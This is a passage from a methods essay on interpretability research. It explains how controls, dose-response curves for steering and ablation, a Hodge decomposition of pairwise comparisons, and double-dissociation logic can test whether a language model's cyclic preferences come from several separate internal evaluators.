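In the table below, an intervention passes a comparison if it removes clearly more cycles than the control does. For reassigned letters, it passes if the new ranking stays the same.

| Control | Rival it tests | What could still explain the result after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | chance or faulty software | anything the real intervention does |
| Random directions of equal size | any push of that size | greater disruption than random directions cause |
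| Random directions with equal KL divergence | general damage | higher gain, or damage confined to comparisons |
| Intact margins, rescaled | a uniform change of gain | a change of gain for some pairs only |
| Shuffled labels | features of the examples unrelated to the label | any other property that goes with the label |
| Unrelated concepts | cycles that any meaningful direction disturbs | a side effect that the unrelated vectors lack |
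| Reassigned letters | a preference for certain labels | a preference for a position, or a rule such as picking the longer option |
| Components of similar importance | the loss of any important component | the loss of one particular ability |
| All of the above | | a new threshold, an unreadable attribute, a simple rule, a specific side effect or a disrupted comparator |

The circular comparator shows why the last row isn't empty. Intervening on random directions, unrelated concepts or other components would hardly change its y coordinate, so an intervention that holds this coordinate at 0.5 could pass every comparison in the table. The controls would correctly show that the cycle depended specifically on that coordinate, but not that the coordinate was an evaluator.

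## What can a dose-response curve show?

Control interventions test whether a different change to the model would have the same effect. Researchers can also vary the strength, or dose, of the real intervention and plot the model's behaviour against the dose. With steering, the dose is the length of the added vector, and a negative dose means subtracting it. With ablation, researchers can vary the dose by removing a tenth of a component's signal, then two tenths, and eventually reversing the signal, much as Ahmad and colleagues did with the neurons behind true-or-false verdicts.

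Testing an intervention at a single strength gives only two points on the curve, the intact model and the altered one, and very different curves can pass through both. The table below gives invented results for two models with ten options each. The researchers show every pair in both orders and record a tie if the model picks a different option each time. The last three columns are the same for both models.

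| Dose | Cyclic triads, model 1 | Cyclic triads, model 2 | Valid answers | Same option in both orders | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 98% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 8% | 62% |

The models look identical at dose 4, but model 1 had already lost its cycles by dose 2. At that dose it still answered every question, almost always made the same choice when the order changed, and did about as well as before on the capability test. Broad damage and empty answers are poor explanations for this loss. Model 2 kept its cycles until position started to decide its answers. By dose 4 nearly every pair is a tie, so hardly any triads are left that could be cyclic.

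The evidence is therefore the order in which things change, and the order researchers observe depends on how precisely they measure each one. A capability test with a 7-point margin of error will seem steady long after a real decline has begun. An average score can also hide the loss of one ability, such as reading prices. Model 1's curve is consistent with such a loss, with a change of gain or threshold, and with a fallback to one simple rule.

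Researchers should also plot the log-odds margins and the cyclic sum, because a count of cycles can't show how close each choice was to changing.

### A small change of weight

In the two-evaluator example near the start, evaluator 1 made 60% of the choices and evaluator 2 made the rest. Let w be evaluator 1's share. Evaluator 1 picks A over B 26.9% of the time and evaluator 2 practically always does, so

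P(A over B) = 0.269w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.731w.

The formula for B over C is the same. Evaluator 2 practically never picks C over A, and evaluator 1 does so 88.1% of the time, so

P(C over A) = 0.881w.

A majority cycle requires all three probabilities to be above 50%. The first formula requires w to be below 0.5/0.731, or 0.684, and the second requires w to be above 0.5/0.881, or 0.568, so the cycle exists only between these values.

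| Evaluator 1's share | A over B, and B over C | C over A | Order | Cyclic triads in single rounds | Cyclic sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | A, B, C | under 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 9% | A, B, C | 8% | 2.74 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 26% | A, B, C | 20% | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 44% | A, B, C | 25% | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 56% | 53% | none | 26% | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 62% | C, B, A | 25% | 0.38 |
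| 0.9 | 34% | 79% | C, B, A | 18% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 27% | 88% | C, B, A | 13% | 0 |

Reducing evaluator 1's share by about 5%, from 0.6 to just under 0.568, is enough to remove the cycle. The model then ranks A, B, C, which is evaluator 2's order, although evaluator 1 still makes more than half of the choices. Increasing evaluator 1's share by 14% produces the order C, B, A, although evaluator 2 still makes nearly a third of the choices. In either case, a researcher who tried only one dose might wrongly report that an evaluator had been silenced.

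Testing more doses would reveal the mistake. If the intervention can completely suppress evaluator 1, A's lead over B should keep growing after the cycle disappears and level off only when evaluator 1 no longer determines any choices. A plateau doesn't prove that this point has been reached, because very strong steering can also produce one, as discussed below.

The table also shows why counting cycles in single rounds gives a poor dose-response curve. Between shares of 0.5 and 0.7, the majority choices go from one ranking to a cycle and then to the opposite ranking, but about 25% of triads remain cyclic throughout.

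### A ranking added on top of a cycle

Now take a model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a log-odds margin of 1, or 73% of the time. An intervention gives it an unrelated preference, for instance for cheerful wording, which scores A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0. Let k be the strength of this preference. The margins become

- A over B: 1 + k
- B over C: 1 + k
- C over A: 1 − 2k

Once k passes 0.5, C no longer leads A, and the model ranks A, B, C. But the cyclic sum, (1 + k) + (1 + k) + (1 − 2k), is 3 for every k.

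| k | A over B | B over C | C over A | Order | Cyclic sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 27% | 99% | C, B, A | 3 |
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | none | 3 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 55% | none | 3 |
| 0.6 | 83% | 83% | 45% | A, B, C | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 5% | A, B, C | 3 |

The intervention added a ranking but removed nothing, so whatever produced the cycle still contributes 1 to every margin. In this example, the cyclic sum reflects this, but a count of cycles wrongly suggests that the source of the cycle is gone.

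Researchers usually won't know how a dose translates into w or k, but they can plot one choice against another instead. If the dose changes only w, the two formulas above combine into

P(A over B) = 1 − 0.83 × P(C over A),

so the probabilities fall on a straight line. If the dose changes only k, the margins fall on a straight line, and A's margin over B rises by 1 whenever C's margin over A falls by 2. The two patterns look alike when all the probabilities are near 50%, so the test needs a wide range of doses. A straight line of probabilities also shows only that the dose shifts choices from one process to another. One of those processes could be guessing.

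### Splitting choices into a ranking part and a cyclic part

The cyclic sum is part of a general method for analysing comparisons, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* for data such as film ratings. They treat the margins as flows between options and split them into two parts. The ranking part consists of differences between the options' scores, which are fitted to the margins by least squares. The cyclic part is the remainder, in which each option's margins average zero. If the model has compared every pair, an option's score is its average margin against all the options, counting its margin against itself as zero.

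They compare this to currency exchange. Suppose a trader changes money from one currency to a second, then to a third, then back to the first. If the trader always ends up with the original amount, every currency has a consistent price, and the logarithms of the three exchange rates add up to zero. A nonzero total means there is an opportunity for profit, much like the money pump.

In a triad, the cyclic part adds one third of the cyclic sum to each margin. At a share of 0.6 in the two-evaluator example, it adds 0.20 to each. The ranking part gives A, B and C scores of 0.04, 0 and −0.04, so the largest gap between scores is 0.09, which is too small to break the cycle. At a share of 0.1, the cyclic part grows to 0.91, but the gap between A and C grows to 3.25, so the model ranks the options.

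So a triad is cyclic only if the cyclic part is larger than every score gap that runs against the cycle, as A's lead over C does here. Singh and Davidov (2026) similarly note in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that, for larger sets, choices with a nonzero cyclic part are likely to be intransitive only if that part dominates. An intervention can therefore remove a cycle by shrinking the cyclic part or by enlarging the ranking part, and the split shows which happened.

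A dose-response curve doesn't show why an intervention restored transitivity. In the two-evaluator example, the cyclic sum is zero when either evaluator is completely gone, but it doesn't fall steadily as an evaluator weakens. As evaluator 1's share falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the sum rises from 0.61 to 2.74, and at a share of 0.001 it would be about 7.3. A researcher who expected the sum to fall would conclude that the intervention was making things worse.

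This happens because log-odds magnify small differences between probabilities near 0% or 100%. At a share of 0.1, the model picks A over B 93% of the time, and B over C equally often. If its choices followed a single scale, it would pick A over C 99.4% of the time. It does so only 91% of the time because evaluator 1 sometimes picks C. These two rates differ by 2.7 in log-odds.

The cyclic sum can also be large in a model with a single evaluator. If evaluator 2 works alone but the model guesses on 10% of questions, the choice probabilities are 95%, 95% and 5%, and the sum is 2.9. The sum can also be nonzero if a model adds normally distributed noise to its scores instead of following the logistic rule. If such a model picks A over B and B over C 84% of the time each, it will pick A over C 97.7% of the time, and the sum is −0.42, although the model has one fixed scale. *The Covariate-Assisted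 Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) points out that the split works whatever rule turns margins into probabilities. But the rule determines the margins, so assuming the wrong rule can add a cyclic part to the results.

Two practical mistakes can have the same result. One is to replace the margins with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The sum for a triad then has an absolute value of 1 or 3, so it is never zero, even when the choices are transitive. The other is to ignore missing answers. Zero cyclic sums in all triads guarantee a single scale only if every pair has an answer. Jiang, Lim and colleagues give an example with missing pairs in which every complete triad is consistent but a loop of six options is not. An intervention that makes the model skip questions could leave such loops in place while removing the triads that would have revealed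 them.

### Smooth curves and abrupt answers

If behaviour changes smoothly as the dose increases, a one-off accident is less likely, but the intervention may still be acting on the wrong thing, because off-target effects can be just as smooth. The common argument that a smooth curve rules this out assumes that damage would look erratic.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out how steering affects a simplified language model and tests the predictions on eleven real ones. As the dose increases in the simplified model, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, and the probabilities of some other concepts fall along S-shaped curves. The model's error in predicting ordinary text also rises smoothly, in proportion to the square of the dose at small doses. In the real models, this error also formed a U-shaped curve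 around zero when plotted against dose.

A real effect can stop growing as the dose increases. For most words connected with the target concept, the probability rose to a peak and then fell as probability shifted to a few other words. At very large doses, the output no longer depended on the prompt, so a curve can level off even if no evaluator has been lost.

*What's in a Name?* (2026) reports steering along a direction linked to how models draw conclusions from parts of a drug's name. Positive doses made such conclusions more common and negative doses made them less common, in a smooth, roughly symmetrical curve. The evidence that the direction was specific came from the controls rather than the curve, since a random direction and one from a much later layer had almost no effect.

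Real effects can also be abrupt. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. With one wording, the model gave 17 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%. Raising a single neuron's activation just before the model answered switched its choice from 17 to 15. At 87.5% of that dose, it still chose 17. The log-odds between the two numbers changed gradually throughout, and by interpolation they were equally likely at about 93% of the dose.

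They then traced how the edit reached the answer. In one test, they restored some of the model's stored activations to their unedited values, which brought back 17, and then put back the edited output of a single attention layer. At the original dose, the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit were then +0.014, so the answer was still 17. At a dose 5% higher, they were −0.005, and the answer was 15. The relative contributions of the parts they tested hardly changed between the doses. If they had looked only at the answers, this layer would have seemed able to carry the effect only at the higher dose.

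Whether an intervention changes a choice depends on how close the choice was to a tie as well as on the size of the intervention's effect. At the higher dose, the edit lowered the log-odds of 7 over 5 by 0.44 with the original wording and by 0.36 with a new one. But the log-odds started at 0.39 with the original wording and at 10.9 with the new one, so with the new wording the answer remained 17. Similarly, the dose at which a cycle disappears may show only how close its weakest choice was to a tie.

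The experiment also shows why researchers should record all three margins in a triad. The original dose raised the log-odds of 17 over 23 by 0.40 while making 17 lose to 15. Someone who measured only 17 against 23 would have concluded that the edit raised the model's preference for 17.

A smooth overall curve can hide abrupt changes in individual triads. If each of 12 cyclic triads becomes transitive at its own dose, the number of cyclic triads falls in small steps that look like a gradual decline. Plotting the triads separately would show whether they share a cause or merely started at different distances from a tie.

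### Choosing the doses

Researchers should fix the range of doses before they see any results, because otherwise they can keep adjusting the dose until the cycles disappear. Huang and Liu's results show how unrepresentative a selected case can be. Only one of the 199 conditions in their main panel, which covered 18 wordings, changed the model's top answer, from 17 to 15. They disclose that they chose it for this reason. However, they had fixed the dose in advance, at a quarter of the typical difference in the neuron's activation between two kinds of prompt.

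Some of the doses tested should lie within the range of values that the model produces naturally. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to names unfamiliar to the model. Earlier researchers had found that strong steering along this feature makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li confirmed this, with refusals rising from 33% to 79%. But when they set the feature to a high natural value at the name itself, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it there to the much higher value that steering reaches raised refusals by 12 points.

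Setting a refusal direction to its normal level for refused requests raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect effects at natural values. If a model's cycles disappear only at doses far outside the natural range, the experiment shows how the model behaves in an unusual state but gives much less evidence about what produced the cycles.

Large doses can also hide an effect. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had models play simple games by choosing "Option J" or "Option P". In an early experiment, large steering doses reversed 78% to 99% of the answers, compared with 10% to 30% for a random direction. Whenever the shift was large, positive doses pushed the model towards J and negative doses towards P, whatever the letters stood for. The researchers had balanced the letters across versions of each game, so these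 shifts cancelled out and the average effect on strategy was close to zero. In a test for cycles, the same balancing would turn every pair into a tie, which would remove all the cycles.

With smaller doses and a corrected direction, steering shifted two Qwen models' choice probabilities towards the better action in all nine games where one action was better whatever the opponent did. The effect on the choices the models generated was not clearly different from zero, which is another reason to plot margins.

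The same dose can have different effects on different prompts. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered models towards judging an answer correct in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. One unit of steering raised the log-odds of that verdict by 2.39 when the models answered yes or no, by 1.30 when "A" meant correct, and by 0.46 when "B" did. Researchers therefore need to measure the whole curve with one answer format or plot it against the size of the change in the model's outputs.

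Researchers should test both positive and negative doses and write down what they expect from each. Huang and Liu did this for the neuron that later changed 17 to 15. They predicted that a positive dose would favour 17 over 23 and a negative dose would do the opposite. The prediction was right for 34 of 36 doses. It was also right for 20 of 36 doses to a control neuron, but those effects were about a tenth as large, so the direction of an effect is weak evidence without its size.

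For a majority cycle, the main explanations predict the following.

| What the dose changes | One sign | Opposite sign | Cyclic sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of choices one of two evaluators makes | A, B, C | C, B, A | varies, and is zero if either evaluator is gone |
| The strength of an added preference | A, B, C | C, B, A | constant |
| A threshold between two criteria | one criterion's ranking | the other criterion's ranking | jumps |
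| The gain on the final margins | same cycle, firmer | same cycle, weaker | changes in proportion |
| General damage | less consistent choices | less consistent choices | zero once all answers are guesses |

Opposite rankings on the two sides of a cycle are therefore good evidence against general damage and against a change in the final gain. They don't show that the model has two evaluators, because an added preference or a shifted threshold also produces them. The cyclic sum can help separate an added preference from a change of weight if researchers measure it at doses where no probability is too close to 0% or 100%. At k = 5, for example, the model with the added preference would pick C over A about once in 8,000 tries, and a small error in that figure would change the sum noticeably.

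## What result would support several evaluators?

Since rival explanations can also produce opposite rankings on the two sides of a cycle, researchers need stronger evidence. They could get it by writing down exactly which rankings they expect before they intervene. Suppose they suspect that components X and Y are both evaluators, and have worked out how each should rank the options. They would then predict five results:

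1. Removing X leaves the ranking predicted for Y.
2. Removing Y leaves the ranking predicted for X.
3. Removing both leaves no consistent ranking based on the options' value.
4. Restoring the removed activity brings back the same cycles.
5. The two surviving rankings, combined with fitted weights, predict the original choices on pairs that played no part in the fitting, including which triads were cyclic.

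The predicted rankings have to come from a source other than the interventions. If researchers think X values low prices and Y values quality, they can rank the products by price and by quality themselves. They can also observe the intact model in cases where only one evaluator should matter, such as choices between products of equal quality.

With three options, a random ranking would match a prediction one time in six, and two random rankings would both match one time in 36. With ten options, a random ranking would match perfectly about once in 3.6 million times, so even a match with a few pairs reversed would be impressive.

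### How the predictions test the rivals

The two-evaluator example from near the start shows how to use fitted weights. Suppose researchers don't know that evaluator 1 makes 60% of the choices. When they remove evaluator 2, the model picks A over B 26.9% of the time. When they remove evaluator 1 instead, it practically always picks A. The intact model picks A 56.1% of the time, so if w is evaluator 1's share,

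0.269w + (1 − w) = 0.561, which gives w = 0.60.

The researchers can now predict the other two pairs without fitting anything else. The model should pick B over C 56% of the time and C over A 53% of the time, which correctly predicts the cycle and its direction. With ten options, the same weight would have to fit all 45 pairs. This is a stricter test than fitting the mixture models of Chawla and colleagues, who had to estimate the rankings from the choices.

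The circular comparator fails this test. Holding one of its coordinates at 0.5 produced the ranking A, C, B, and holding the other at 0.5 produced C, A, B. The two altered models picked B over C 46% and 30% of the time, so any weighted average of them lies between 30% and 46%. The intact comparator picked B over C 70% of the time, which is outside that range.

The threshold rule for products fails too. Without prices, the model always picks the higher-quality product. Without quality, it chooses at random between neighbouring products and picks basic over premium. The intact model always picks standard over basic, which is possible only if the quality ranking has all the weight. But then it would never pick basic over premium, and it always does.

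Switching the ablation off is bound to bring back the original cycles, because the model is then the same as before. Researchers can learn more by restoring only part of what they removed. For example, if they ablated a whole attention head, they could put back only the activity that they think carries X's values. If the same cycles return, losing the rest of the head's activity did not remove them. As a control, they could put back activity recorded with different options, which shouldn't restore those cycles.

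| Result | Explanations it strains | What could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing X leaves Y's ranking | general damage, answers that ignore the options | a simple rule that agrees with Y |
| Removing Y leaves X's ranking | fallback to one simple rule, which should give the same ranking after both removals | two different side effects |
| Removing both leaves no ranking by value | a rule or side effect that supplies a ranking of its own | a model that can no longer read the options |
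| Restoring part of X's activity restores the cycles | harm from the replacement value or from the loss of something else | loss of information about one attribute |
| Weighted rankings predict the original choices | a circular comparator, a threshold rule | one process that considers a randomly chosen attribute each time |

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they use brain injuries to work out how a healthy mind is organised. Their best-known solution is double dissociation, which the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber defined in 1955 (Davies, *Double Dissociation*, 2010). In a double dissociation, one patient performs normally on task I but badly on task II, while another, with damage in a different place, shows the reverse.

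A single patient isn't enough to show that two tasks use separate systems, because one task may be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but can't run, because running demands more of the same knee.

The classic case concerns memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but could still repeat six digits. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Under that theory, nobody could have poor short-term memory and normal long-term learning. But a patient known as KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits and still learned new word pairs normally. When the psychologist Tim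 Shallice heard about KF, he replied that the combination was "theoretically impossible". Together, the two patients shifted opinion towards a theory with separate routes into short-term and long-term memory.

Removing X and Y in turn has the same structure. Removing X should eliminate the choices that follow X's ranking and leave intact those that follow Y's, and removing Y should do the reverse.

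### What the critics of double dissociation found

Shallice showed in 1988 that a careless definition of double dissociation can mislead. Suppose one system performs two tasks, I and II. Performance on task I holds up under mild damage but drops sharply under severe damage, while performance on task II declines steadily. The figures below are invented.

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 95% | 70% |
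| Patient with severe damage | 20% | 40% |

One patient may do better on task A than on task B, and another may do the reverse, even though both have damage to the same system. Shallice therefore required each patient to outperform the other on one of the tasks. Different amounts of damage to a single system can't produce that pattern, because the patient with less damage should do at least as well on both.

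The ranking predictions meet this requirement. In the two-evaluator example, removing evaluator 2 raises the rate of choosing C over A from 53% to 88%, and removing evaluator 1 lowers it to almost zero. Weakening a single fixed scale would move its choice rates towards 50% but wouldn't produce two firm and opposite rankings.

Davies describes a harder case in which both tasks use the same two modules but depend on them to different degrees, so partial damage to one module mainly affects task I and partial damage to the other mainly affects task II. The circular comparator resembles this case because both coordinates take part in every comparison, but ablating one leaves a different ranking from ablating the other. Only the test with fitted weights revealed that the comparator used the coordinates together.

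Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, identifies two more sources of error: differences between people before their injuries, and reorganisation of the brain afterwards. He argues that these errors are probably not critical, because findings from patients largely agree with findings from healthy people. Researchers studying a language model can avoid individual differences by making both ablations in copies of the same model, but reorganisation remains a problem because of self-repair.

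Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined an artificial neural network that pronounced words through their meanings. Removing 20% of the connections from the letters severely impaired its reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections that refine a word's meaning had the opposite effect. Every connection helped process both kinds of word. Davies explains that concrete words had more features in this network, so the refining connections could do more to correct errors in them.

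Malharin and colleagues built a simpler network and damaged 100 copies of it, removing between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged only the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Random damage to one set of connections therefore produced both halves of a double dissociation. However, this is a lenient standard, since a few of 100 copies are likely to show the less common pattern.

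A stricter experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, which Davies also describes, shows how rare such cases can be. They trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged it in 13,720 random ways. By their strictest standard, 126 damaged networks lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and only one did the reverse. The chance that two of these networks picked at random would form a double dissociation is

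2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720),

or about 1.3 in a million. But anyone free to search all 13,720 networks for the best pair would find one. A researcher who tests hundreds of components and reports the two that left the neatest rankings has the same freedom, which is why it matters that X, Y and their rankings are on paper before the experiment.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, because each helps carry out a simple operation, such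 as addition, that the game happens to need. A naive researcher might wrongly call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The ranking predictions partly answer this objection. Many kinds of damage can break a game, but a correct ranking prediction is like predicting that removing a transistor will make the processor play a particular different game, which is much harder to produce by accident. A component could still matter only because it does something basic that choosing by price requires, such as comparing two numbers. Jonas and Kording also doubt that their findings would generalise to other games. Researchers can check for these problems by predicting the rankings of new options and by testing whether the component matters for tasks that involve comparing numbers but no preferences.

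More of Plaut's objection remains, because the test with fitted weights can rule out particular networks without separate parts, such as the circular comparator, but not all such networks. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats its ablation results as a stress test of the model, not as a guide to what a component normally does.

Davies accepts that double dissociation proves nothing by itself, but argues that neuropsychologists never needed proof. Like other scientists, they infer the best available explanation, and the artificial networks matter because they add serious competing explanations. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater similarly argues that double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for finding modules, but that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it.

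### How much controls change the probability

Davies describes this kind of evidence with Bayes' rule. A theory's odds after an experiment equal its odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the theory is true than if it is false.

Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that a model has several evaluators, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. If restored transitivity is 1.5 times as likely when the model has several evaluators as when it doesn't, observing it raises the odds to 0.64, or a probability of 39%. If the full pattern of results, including controls, is 10 times as likely, the odds rise to 4.3, or a probability of 81%. The following invented figures would give those ratios.

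| Result | Chance with several evaluators | Chance without | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity returns | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| All five predictions succeed, with controls | 30% | 3% | 10 | 81% |

The full pattern is unlikely even if the model has several evaluators, because the experiment can fail in many ways. It is better evidence than restored transitivity alone only because rival explanations produce it so rarely. Restored transitivity also supports several evaluators, but it raises their probability only to 39%, so the model is still more likely not to have them.

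Multiplying the five predictions' ratios as if the predictions were independent would be a mistake, because a single rival might pass all of them. Suppose that 7 of the rivals' 70 percentage points belong to an explanation that would produce the full pattern as often as real evaluators would, and the other 63 belong to explanations that never would. If all five predictions hold, the 63 points are eliminated and the odds are 30 to 7 in favor of several evaluators, which is again 81%. Repeating the experiment with more options or more control vectors can't raise this figure if the surviving rival would pass those tests too, so researchers would need a test that it would fail.

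Researchers also need to estimate how likely the result is under each theory. Plunkett and Bandelow put the chance of a double dissociation in a single network at 1.3 in a million, but Davies points out that the comparison also requires the corresponding figure for a network with two routes. If that were also about one in a million, a double dissociation would favour neither theory. For preferences, researchers could estimate both probabilities using models with installed evaluators.

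### When a model with several evaluators fails the test

Given the figures in the table, a model with several evaluators would fail to show the full pattern 70% of the time. A failure should therefore lower the probability that the model has several evaluators only from 30% to 24%.

One reason for failure may be that the model has more evaluators than researchers expected. Chawla and colleagues trace the idea that consistent rankings can combine into a cycle to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox. Suppose a model has three evaluators with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Each always follows its ranking and makes a third of the choices.

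| | All three evaluators | After removing the one that ranks C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% |
| B over C | 67% | 100% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% |
| Cyclic triads in single rounds | 33% | 25% |

Removing one evaluator leaves two pairs tied, so there is no clear ranking, and a quarter of single rounds are still cyclic. With slightly different weights and strengths, the two remaining evaluators could still produce a full majority cycle, as in the original two-evaluator example. A researcher who expected only two evaluators might conclude that the ablated component wasn't an evaluator. The researcher has to remove two evaluators together to see the ranking of the third.

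A real evaluator may also survive an ablation because the model spreads it over many directions, as may have happened with Gemma's preference vector. If 20 directions carry equal parts of its signal, deleting one removes only 5% of it. Other parts of the network can also compensate for the loss.

Something similar happens with language ability. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal would make a model show the symptoms of a language disorder, such as Broca's aphasia. The search used two tasks, "Cinderella" and "sandwich". Of 18 sets, only one produced the intended level of impairment on both tasks. Some pairs of sets shared heads, but removing only the shared heads never produced that level on either task. Components found with one kind of prompt may therefore be only part of what the model uses, and removing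 them may have little effect on another kind of prompt.

Researchers should check that the ablation removed the evaluator before they treat a failed prediction as evidence against it. They can train a new probe to predict X's values from the altered model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is still there and may still be affecting the choices.

### Can researchers locate separate value signals?

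The design assumes that researchers can find X and Y and remove one without disturbing the other. Two recent studies suggest that this will be difficult.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied ten values, including honesty, privacy and helpfulness. They wrote requests that put two values in conflict, such as a request for a glowing review of a café the user had never visited. Another language model scored from 0 to 100 how well each response preserved each value, and the difference between the scores showed which value the response had preserved better.

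They then looked for directions in the activations that predicted the winner. A single axis worked for many conflicts. They gave each value a number, called its loading, and used the difference between two loadings to predict the winner of conflicts between values they had never compared directly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average accuracy was 0.69 to 0.81 across five models. Adding a second axis brought little improvement.

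Steering one model, Qwen2.5-7B, along directions built in this way changed the outcome by 42.8 points on average, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to that specific conflict and 3.2 for random directions. In 86% of 90 comparisons, a direction fitted to one pair of values also shifted the outcome of a different conflict as intended, by more than 10 points.

If one axis carries most conflicts, researchers who ablate an "honesty" direction may affect privacy and helpfulness as well. The axis could even produce a cycle by itself. In Che and Wu's formula, the margin of one value over another is

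(λ₁ − λ₂) × z,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two loadings and z is the activation along the axis. Suppose three values have loadings of 2, 1 and 0. If z is 1 whenever neighbouring values conflict, 2 beats 1 and 1 beats 0. But if z is −1 on requests that put the outer two in conflict, 0 beats 2 and completes a cycle. For any single z the three margins are consistent, so the cycle comes entirely from the differences between requests.

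The evidence for a single axis is incomplete. The axis predicts conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy better than conflicts between protective values such as privacy and fairness, so separate signals for the protective values could exist outside it. Che and Wu steered only one model at one layer, and they say further causal tests are needed to identify the mechanism the model itself uses.

The other study, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026), found more than one signal for the same value across ten human values, such as benevolence and power. For each value, the researchers built one vector from responses in which a model expressed the value without being instructed to, and another from responses to prompts that told it to prioritise the value. The two vectors partly overlapped, so the researchers subtracted the overlap and steered with what remained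 to test what was unique to each.

The table shows how much each vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores for the target values, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Steering vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Without instructions | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| With instructions | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Without instructions, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
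| With instructions, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the vector from instructed responses kept 73% of its effect, and the other kept 27%. In free answers, both kept about half. How separate the two signals appear therefore depends on whether researchers use a questionnaire or free answers.

The part unique to instructed responses also doesn't look like a second evaluator. The differences between the two vectors pointed in similar directions across the ten values, and Han and colleagues link the shared direction to following instructions in general. Their experiments only added or amplified signals, so they don't show what would remain after removing one. Neither study tested whether removing one value signal leaves another's ranking intact.

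*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence. The attention heads it associates with different values are mostly only weakly correlated, and where honesty and harmlessness share heads, they mostly use nearly perpendicular directions. But random directions in a space with so many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this shows only that the signals could be separate. It doesn't show that the model can lose one and still use the other.

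### Are two criteria in one comparison two evaluators?

Suppose researchers solved all of these practical problems and found a model that compares products by price and by quality. Removing either one leaves a ranking by the other. The model might have two evaluators, or it might have one evaluator that considers both price and quality.

There is a good case for counting the two criteria as two evaluators. Each gives every product a position on a scale, and researchers can remove either while the other continues to work. A voter who cares only about price and another who cares only about quality would produce the same two rankings, and we would count them as two voters. Requiring evaluators to take turns also seems arbitrary. Two evaluators could combine their outputs through a threshold, and the model would then fail the test with fitted weights even though both were present.

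The argument for a single evaluator is that representing a price is different from preferring a lower one. A component that represents prices would also help the model add up a bill. The preference for cheaper products may exist only in the step that compares two products, and that step uses both criteria. On this view, removing the price information takes away one input to the only evaluator, much as covering a wine's label changes a taster's ranking without removing a taster.

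Under the definition used here, researchers must be able to change one evaluator while the others stay the same, which suggests an experiment. They could try to reverse how price affects the model's choices without changing its information about the products. If the model then favors expensive products but still reports every price correctly and treats quality as before, some part of it evaluates price separately. If every intervention that changes how it treats price also changes how it treats quality, one evaluator probably handles both.

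Someone who only wants to predict what the model will buy after it loses access to prices doesn't need to know how many evaluators it has. But the number matters for shard theory, because a drive that competes with others should be able to guide the model by itself in some contexts. A criterion that influences choices only inside one fixed comparison is not a drive in that sense, even if removing it makes every cycle disappear.
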